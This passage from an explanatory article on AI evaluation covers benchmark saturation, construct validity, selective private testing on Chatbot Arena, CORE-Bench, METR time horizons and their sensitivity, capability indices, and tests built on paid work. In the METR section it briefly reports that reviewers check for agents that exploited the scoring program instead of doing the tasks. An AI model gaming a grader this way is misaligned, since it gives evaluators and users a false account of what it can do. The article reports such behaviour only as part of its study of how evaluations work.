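Several supposed safeguards against saturation made no clear difference. Tests with free-form answers were about as saturated as multiple-choice tests. Multilingual tests looked more durable than English ones, but they were also 16 months younger on average. Tests written by experts did seem to last longer than crowdsourced ones of similar age.

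Akhtar and colleagues also conclude that keeping the questions private doesn't prevent saturation, but they had 56 public benchmarks and only four private ones. If secrecy halved the rate of saturation from 48% to 24%, a sample of four private benchmarks would still contain two or more saturated ones about a quarter of the time. The result is good evidence that secrecy doesn't guarantee against saturation, but it can't rule out a large benefit. Secrecy can also make scores more trustworthy by preventing contamination, even if the top models still end up with similar scores.

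Of the 60 benchmarks, 40 had documented faults such as wrong answers or contamination. Akhtar and Reuel consider saturation most harmful on tests with such faults, because people may wrongly believe that a question about a model's abilities is settled.

### What 445 benchmarks claim to measure

Bean and colleagues studied the validity of benchmarks rather than their lifespan. They searched 46,114 papers from six leading conferences and found 2,189 whose titles or abstracts mentioned both benchmarks and language models. A language model screened out most of the unsuitable papers, then 29 experts checked the remaining 522 and kept 445.

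The experts answered a set of questions about each paper. For 46 papers chosen at random, two people answered the questions separately. Their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. On a question with three possible answers, that means agreeing about 68% of the time, so the review's percentages are less exact than their decimal places suggest.

Most of the papers (78.2%) defined what they were trying to measure, but 47.8% of those definitions concerned contested ideas such as harmlessness, so two benchmarks with the same label may measure different things. Fewer than 10% of the papers used complete real-world tasks, such as writing a working database query for a user's request.

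Many designers also used whatever questions were easy to obtain. Bean and colleagues cite AIME, an American school mathematics contest. Because students take it without calculators, its problems use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a model's score is a poor guide to how it would handle larger numbers.

About half of the papers offered evidence of validity, but in some cases this was only the authors' suggestion that their design better captured what users wanted.

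*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) suggests a stricter check that uses the scores themselves. If several benchmarks measure mathematical reasoning, models' scores on them should rise and fall together, and the pattern of correlations should also distinguish them from tests of other abilities. The second condition matters because a newer model often does better at almost everything, which would make even unrelated tests correlate. Only 35.2% of the papers in Bean's review compared their results with another benchmark of a similar ability.

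### Private testing at Chatbot Arena

On Chatbot Arena, a website launched in 2023, visitors type any request, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The votes take the place of an answer key, and the operators turn them into ratings with a method similar to chess's Elo system. A model with a 50-point lead over another should win about 57% of the votes between them. Visitors keep asking new questions, so a model gains little from memorising old answers.

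Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, analysed data from 2 million of these contests. They found that some companies could also improve their ratings by testing many unreleased versions of a model in private and publishing only the one they preferred. Meta tested 27 such versions before it released Llama 4 in 2025. The version it then made public entered the leaderboard in second place, according to the paper's conference abstract.

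Part of the gain from choosing the best of many versions is luck. If every rating has a standard error of 5 points, the highest-rated of 27 identical models will score about 10 points too high on average. The rest of the gain comes from real differences between versions, because the company can choose whichever one Arena's voters like best.

To show the effect of luck, Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of a model. The copies received ratings of 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models in between. LMArena's reply, *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, objected that the difference is only noise because the margins of error overlap. That is true, but it supports the complaint, because a company that could keep the better of the two ratings would gain four places by chance.

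The two sides also disagreed about the size of the effect. Singh's team simulated 20 private versions and found a gain of about 50 points. The operators were responding to an earlier estimate of about 100 points, which they argued in *Feedback on Figure 7* depended entirely on how much the researchers had assumed the versions would vary. Their own simulation used identical models, so it counted only luck, whereas Singh's also included real differences between versions. They found a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes, and this gain would disappear as new votes came in.

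The version of a model that LMArena's voters like best may not be the best at anything else, though LMArena considers it a good thing if testing helps companies find their best model. In April 2025 its operators said Meta should have made it clearer that its listed Llama 4 model was customised "to optimize for human preference" (statement reproduced by the programmer Simon Willison, 2025). They then added the version that people could download.

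Singh and colleagues also trained models on different amounts of Arena data. Raising its share of the training mix from zero to 70% increased the win rate on ArenaHard, a fixed test based on Arena prompts, from 23.5% to 49.9%, with limited benefit on other tasks. LMArena replied that ArenaHard has only 500 questions and uses an AI judge, so the result may not apply to ratings based on human votes.

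Several of the paper's authors work at Cohere, an AI company whose models compete on the site, and LMArena has its own reputation to defend. Willison was disappointed that the operators' first reply did not address the main complaint, that companies could quietly withdraw their lower scores.

The operators have since changed some rules. From May 2025, LMArena (2025) marked a rating as provisional until 2,000 new votes came in if the company had tested more than ten versions at once. The site later changed its name to Arena, and its *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026) extends a similar label to any model tested anonymously before release. These labels reduce the effect of luck on ratings, but companies can still test several versions and keep the results private, whereas Singh and colleagues had wanted every score published.

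In June 2026 the site added Agent Arena, which ranks models on longer jobs by what users do, such as downloading a finished file or correcting a mistake. One of its measures rewarded models for fixing an error after a user's correction, so models that made no errors got no credit. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) records a correction to this measure in September.

### CORE-Bench after its accuracy saturated

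In *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers replace benchmarks too quickly once the top scores bunch together. They studied CORE-Bench Hard, in which an AI agent receives the code and data behind a scientific paper and must get the code running and answer questions about the results.

High scores made the benchmark's faults easier to find, because weaker agents had seldom got far enough to run into them. Nadgir's team found errors in 15 tasks and shortcuts in 20, such as files that already contained the answer. They repaired or removed these tasks and added ten more, for a total of 39. Accuracy was still saturated, with the best agent solving all 39 and several others solving 38. The top agents also did about as well on 19 further tasks, mostly from engineering, physics and economics, so they hadn't merely adapted to the original fields.

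The agents still differed on other measurements. GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4 on its high setting both scored 97.4%, but GPT-5.3-Codex cost about 60% less to run. The harness made an even larger difference. On its medium setting, GPT-5.4 scored 94.9% with OpenAI's Codex and 51.3% with an open-source harness called CORE-Agent. Claude Opus 4.6 did slightly better with CORE-Agent than with Anthropic's own harness, so no harness was best for every model.

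Equal scores could also reflect different abilities. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 82.1% with each of two harnesses, but the outcomes differed on 12 of the 39 tasks. Nadgir and colleagues also asked five agents after each attempt how confident they were of success. The agents succeeded 93% of the time but put their chances at 32% on average, and their confidence distinguished successes from failures no better than guessing.

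Finally, the team measured whether an agent helps a person do this work. Five people tried to reproduce results from 20 papers in machine learning and social science, in 25 sessions with an agent and 25 without. Working alone took them 2.11 times as long. The true difference may be larger, because five of the sessions without an agent reached the three-hour limit and none of the sessions with one did. In 19 of the 25 sessions with an agent, the agent did all the work after a person started it.

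All five participants helped write the paper, and the team had no independently verified answers to check most of the results against. The trial is therefore better evidence that agents save time than that they get the right answer, which the benchmark's accuracy score was meant to measure.

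## Time horizons and capability indices, the measures now in use

When researchers replace a saturated benchmark with a harder one, they can't compare the new scores directly with the old ones, because scoring 60% on the new test may take more ability than scoring 95% on the old one. Two kinds of measure are meant to track progress across such changes. METR, the testing organisation, rates AI systems by the length of the tasks they can complete, measured by how long the tasks take people. Other groups combine many benchmarks into an index, which can continue as individual tests drop out.

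### From stopwatch to time horizon

A system's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes with a stated probability, usually 50%. METR introduced the measure in March 2025 and explains it in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. The method has four steps:

1. Skilled people attempt each task against the clock. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times as the task's length, so a task that took three people one, two and four hours counts as two hours long.
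2. An AI agent tries each task several times, and a program marks every attempt as a success or a failure.
3. METR fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped line that falls from nearly 100% success on very short tasks towards zero on very long ones.
4. METR reads off the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

The curve has the form

ln(p / (1 − p)) = s × log₂(h / t)

where p is the agent's chance of success, t is the human time for the task, h is the 50% time horizon and s is the slope, which sets how fast success falls each time the task doubles in length.

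Suppose an agent has a horizon of 4 hours and a slope of 0.6 (an illustrative value). A 16-hour task is two doublings longer than 4 hours, so the right-hand side is −1.2 and the agent succeeds 1 / (1 + e^1.2) = 23% of the time. For 80% success, the left-hand side must be ln 4, or 1.39, so the task must be 1.39 / 0.6 = 2.3 doublings shorter than 4 hours. That is a task of about 48 minutes.

| Human time for the task | Agent's chance of success |
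|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 86% |
| 48 minutes | 80% |
| 1 hour | 77% |
| 4 hours | 50% |
| 16 hours | 23% |
| 64 hours | 8% |

The horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks an agent can do, based on how long they take people. People often mistake it for the time an agent can work on its own, but agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. The 50% success rate is an average across tasks, and the chance of success on a particular task can be much higher or lower. When GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, METR found that it always solved about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, never solved another third and had mixed results on the rest. A long task also has to be a single piece of work. A thousand separate one-hour maths problems are still one-hour tasks, because a thousand people could each do one.

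### Old faults avoided and kept

Exam scores stop at 100%, but the time a task takes a person has no upper limit, so in principle METR can keep adding longer tasks. Each task has its own human time, so METR doesn't need a single human score for machines to pass. Agents have to write and run software instead of answering questions about it. About 85% of the tasks are private, which limits contamination, and reviewers check suspicious runs for agents that exploited the scoring program instead of doing the work.

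The human times are less well supported than the method suggests. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that a task typically had about four human attempts. For 29% of the tasks, METR had no valid measurement, often because too few people succeeded, and used an expert's figure instead.

The tasks are also neater than most work, since each one is self-contained and a program can score it. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judged the whole result. Similarly, software maintainers rejected many patches that had passed the tests. METR timed people who were new to each task, so a two-hour task is one that takes a freelancer with no background in the project two hours. Someone who knew the code might need much less time. For these reasons, METR says even an 8-hour horizon would not mean AI could automate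 every job.

### Running out of long tasks

METR enlarged its task suite in January 2026 because the best models were solving most of the old one. *Time Horizon 1.1* describes an increase from 170 tasks to 228. The number of tasks that take people 8 hours or more rose from 14 to 31, but METR had measured human times for only five of those 31 and estimated the rest.

The change of tasks also altered the record of past progress. Estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. These revisions made recent growth look faster. The doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, although the doubling time since 2019 stayed at about 196 days. METR thinks the new tasks probably had a slightly different mix of difficulty.

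The larger suite was adequate for only weeks. In January, Ajeya Cotra forecast that the longest time horizon at the end of 2026 would be about 24 hours. In March, her *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had already reached about 12 hours, up from about 5 for the model released two and a half months earlier. But the 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR needs tasks that an agent often fails to find the task length at which it succeeds half the time, and few of the suite's tasks were long enough.

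In May METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the existing tasks. The scale has no upper limit, but the suite contained no task longer than 30 hours, and it had saturated about 14 months after METR introduced the measure.

### The November update

METR published new results on 20 November. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report that these capabilities are also "getting harder to measure". The update adds more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review, some abilities continued to improve exponentially, but models were weaker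 at tasks that require judgment than at coding.

In one of the judgment tasks, models designed new tests of AI, and METR's researchers scored the designs. METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", where models a year earlier had been "clearly below the bar". Its staff still didn't consider any of the designs useful, so a design can evidently pass METR's bar without being one its researchers would use. In another task, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

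One likely reason for the gap is that trial-and-error training works well in programming and mathematics but is hard to apply when nobody can quickly tell whether an answer is good. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found faster progress on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, and warns that progress may not have sped up as much in work that is harder to check.

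Judgment is also harder to test, just as the designers of the Winograd schemas found explanations harder to test. A panel of METR employees scores much less exactly than a program does. Matt Putz, one of the researchers, expects trends on such tasks to remain difficult to establish. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed the more creative tests but said much more work was needed.

### Whether equal steps are equally hard

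Newspapers have compared the time-horizon chart with Moore's law, and campaigners for slowing AI development have cited it. But unlike the number of transistors on a chip, a time horizon is a statistical estimate that depends partly on METR's assumptions.

METR assumes in its formula that every doubling of the time a human needs for a task makes it harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian tested this on the results of 26 models. They estimated each task's difficulty from which models had solved it, then fitted a flexible curve, called a spline, to the relationship between difficulty and human time. The curve was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so a half-hour task in METR's suite was hardly more difficult for an AI than a two-minute one.

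A model can therefore go from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one with a modest improvement, but it needs a much larger improvement to go from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and look the same size on the chart. The correction mostly affects models of the GPT-4 era, which have horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. The old and new curves are nearly the same for the strongest models. The new curves made better predictions than the old ones on tasks held back from the fitting, by all 12 measures that Nguyen and Fithian used.

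They don't dispute that horizons have grown exponentially. When they plotted each model's ability without converting it into human time, then rescaled the result, they got almost exactly METR's published figures. So METR's chart may be a good record of ability at software tasks, with time labels that are somewhat wrong in one stretch.

How difficulty changes with task length beyond 30 hours is unknown. If it levels off again, horizons could jump from a week to a year with little real improvement, and if it climbs steeply, large improvements could barely lengthen them. The time a task takes people may also be a poor guide to difficulty for other kinds of work. Nguyen and Fithian cite METR's own finding that it predicted success poorly on video-understanding tasks, and a 2026 study that found the same across a wide range of jobs.

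Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues more broadly that no measure of AI capability has equal units. One more degree Celsius is always the same amount of extra heat, but nobody knows whether one more point, or one more doubling, is always the same amount of extra ability. Without such a scale, he argues, we can't say whether AI progress is exponential or stalling. This is a strong objection to treating the shape of a curve as a fact about intelligence. It matters less to an employer who wants to know whether an agent can do a particular three-hour job, because that doesn't depend on equal units.

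### How much the estimates move

Other critics, METR among them, have looked at how much a horizon depends on the analysis. METR examined its own modelling in March 2026, after finding a mistake that had made its curves too shallow and raised recent models' horizons by up to 20%. It then tried other reasonable choices, with these effects on the 50% horizon:

| Change to the analysis | Effect |
|---|---|
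| Use only private tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 falls 40%, from 11 h 59 min to 7 h 11 min |
| Use a different curve | Up to 35% lower for recent models |
| Correct for errors in human times | Perhaps 30% lower for the strongest models, but anything from 0 to 60% is possible |
| Count no task as longer than 8 hours | 10% to 15% lower for recent models |

Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks. Excluding them lowered Opus 4.6's time horizon almost entirely because this removed a handful of tasks about optimising machine-learning code, at which the model was particularly good. A few tasks can therefore change a time horizon by hours.

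The logistic curve can also lower a model's 50% horizon when its results improve. METR took Opus 4.6's results and changed every failure on a task shorter than 15 minutes into a success. The 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while the 80% horizon almost doubled, to over 2 hours. The original curve had to be shallow to fit those few failures on short tasks, and a shallow curve reaches 50% at a longer task length. Once the failures were gone, the curve could drop more steeply.

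Most of these changes leave the estimate inside METR's confidence interval, which is very wide. METR considers the choice of tasks the largest source of uncertainty, often a factor of two in either direction.

In November the blogger ErnestScribbler (2026) pointed out in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* that METR's usual analysis treats the time people need for each task as exactly known and ignores those who tried the task and failed. Counting the failures raises horizons by 28% to 47%, since people who gave up would presumably have needed longer. A systematic error as large as the usual spread between people would move horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Yet the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

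The trend is steadier than the horizons because an error that multiplies every human time by the same factor also multiplies every horizon by that factor, without changing the growth rate. At a doubling time of 131 days, a factor of 2.3 shifts the date at which models reach a given horizon by about five months.

Errors that differ between short and long tasks could change the trend. METR thinks its time estimates for the longest tasks are probably too high, because the most extreme values in noisy data tend to be exaggerated. This would make recent growth look too fast. ErnestScribbler suspects that stronger programmers may have attempted the harder tasks, which would make long tasks look shorter than they are for a typical programmer and make growth look too slow. Only METR has the data to check ErnestScribbler's suspicion.

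### One scale from many tests

The time horizon depends on one suite of tasks. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* instead combines many benchmarks into a single scale, using item-response theory, the statistics that examiners use to compare pupils who sat different papers. The method, set out in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, gives each model one number for its capability, C, and each benchmark a difficulty, D, and a slope, a. The expected score is

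score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

A computer then finds the values that best fit all the published scores at once. Models that have taken two benchmarks link them together. In this invented example, both slopes are 1:

| Model | Easier test | Harder test |
|---|---|---|
| X | 73% | – |
| Y | 95% | 27% |
| Z | – | 73% |

On the easier test, the formula puts Y about 2 units above X, and on the harder test it puts Z about 2 units above Y. So Z is about 4 units above X, although X and Z never took the same test. Z would have scored over 99% on the easier test, which could hardly distinguish it from a still better model.

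Such an index can remain useful after any one of its tests saturates. Epoch AI can add harder tests and place them on the same scale using models that took both the old and new ones. A developer also gains less from tuning a model for one benchmark when that score is one among many. However, the index has no natural unit, so its scores are meaningful only in comparison with each other, whereas a reader who has never heard of METR can understand a horizon of 4 hours.

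A capability index retains the faults of the individual tests it combines. On MMLU, for example, faulty questions limit a perfect system to a score of about 93.5%. With a slope of 1, the formula would place that system only 2.7 units above the test's difficulty, so the missing points would count as a lack of ability. Contamination raises scores. If most of the tests cover mathematics and programming, the index mainly measures ability in those subjects.

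Anyone who sums up a model in a single number also assumes that its abilities rise together, as they mostly do in people. Yet Gemini 3.1 Pro solved more than twice as many chess puzzles as an Anthropic model that matched it on Epoch AI's index. Such an index is more useful for tracking the general pace of progress, as METR did with Anthropic's in-house index, than for predicting how well a model will do a particular job.

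Artificial Analysis, the testing company, uses a simpler index, a weighted average of test scores. Scores on this index aren't comparable before and after a change of tests, which is why GPT-5.5's coding score jumped when the company dropped SWE-bench Pro. In October the company moved its main index mostly to private data. That makes it harder for developers to train on the questions, but outsiders can no longer check them for mistakes. Outside auditors found many of the faults in MMLU and Humanity's Last Exam.

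### Twelve minutes at OpenAI

None of these measures records what AI does in an ordinary working week. OpenAI and Google have published some data on that, and the technology writer Ramez Naam compared it with the charts. OpenAI reported in November that its models did worse on real tasks from its employees than on METR's original suite.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, converted models' scores on Epoch AI's index into 80% METR horizons because METR had not measured the newest models. For the same models, the converted horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure for its internal work and 41 times as long as Google's. For the best model available on 1 September, the converted horizon is 26.7 hours, which Naam puts at 133 times OpenAI's central estimate and 177 times Google's. Those ratios imply that AI could do only about 12 minutes of real work at OpenAI,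 and 9 at Google, with 80% reliability.

The ratios of 33 and 41 are the fairer comparison, since the larger ones compare the best model anywhere with whatever models the two companies were using. Even the smaller ratios depend on a conversion between two scales, in a range where METR had few tasks to check the conversion. Naam also answers critics who say that Epoch AI's index may be the wrong measure to start from, that Anthropic may be far ahead of the other two companies, and that some real tasks are impossible.

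Impossible tasks could greatly shorten an agent's 80% horizon. Suppose nobody could complete 15% of the tasks given to the agent with a 4-hour horizon and a slope of 0.6, perhaps because the instructions were wrong. To succeed at 80% of all the tasks, the agent would have to succeed at 94% of the possible ones, and its 80% horizon would fall from 48 minutes to about 10. If 20% of the tasks were impossible, it would have no 80% horizon.

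A flatter curve has a similar effect. In an office, a task's success may depend less on its length and more on missing information or a colleague's preferences. If the slope were 0.3 instead of 0.6, the agent's 50% horizon would still be 4 hours, but its 80% horizon would again be about 10 minutes. Some of the gap between Naam's figures could therefore reflect unreliable work at every length rather than a large difference in the longest tasks models can manage. That unreliability would still be a problem for anyone who depends on the results.

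Naam's evidence about growth may matter more than the ratios. If horizons on real work stayed 33 times shorter than on METR's tasks, and both kept doubling every 131 days, real work would lag by less than two years. But he reports that OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than the charted trend, so the gap was widening. Four months at one company is a short record, and employees may have given the models harder work over that period.

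### Measures built on paid work

Other researchers build tests from work people are paid to do. OpenAI's GDPval, released in September 2025, covers 44 occupations, from nursing to film editing. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience based the tasks on their own work, such as a legal brief or an engineering drawing. Other professionals then compared a model's result with a human expert's without knowing which was which. At first the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied 47.6% of the comparisons. GPT-5.2 reached 70.9% that December.

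The Remote Labor Index, which the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI released a month after GDPval, produced very different results. It consists of 240 projects that clients had paid freelancers to complete, including architecture, video animation and game development. Half of the projects had taken the freelancer more than 11 hours. Evaluators judged whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work as at least as good as the freelancer's. The best agent in October 2025 met this standard on 2.5% of the projects.

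Both tests used real paid work and human judges, and they were published within weeks of each other. Much of the difference lies in the tasks. GDPval provided background files and clear instructions for a limited piece of work, usually a document, spreadsheet or presentation, to be completed in a single attempt. The freelance projects were longer and often required several kinds of file to fit together, including sound, video and 3D models, so one broken part could make the whole project fail.

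These tests measure tasks by price, which people outside AI understand, just as they understand METR's measure, time. The tests are expensive to run because professionals have to read or watch every result. Judges can also disagree about quality, which doesn't happen with a scoring program. GDPval leaves out a large part of most jobs, such as finding out what the client wants and revising the work after a complaint.
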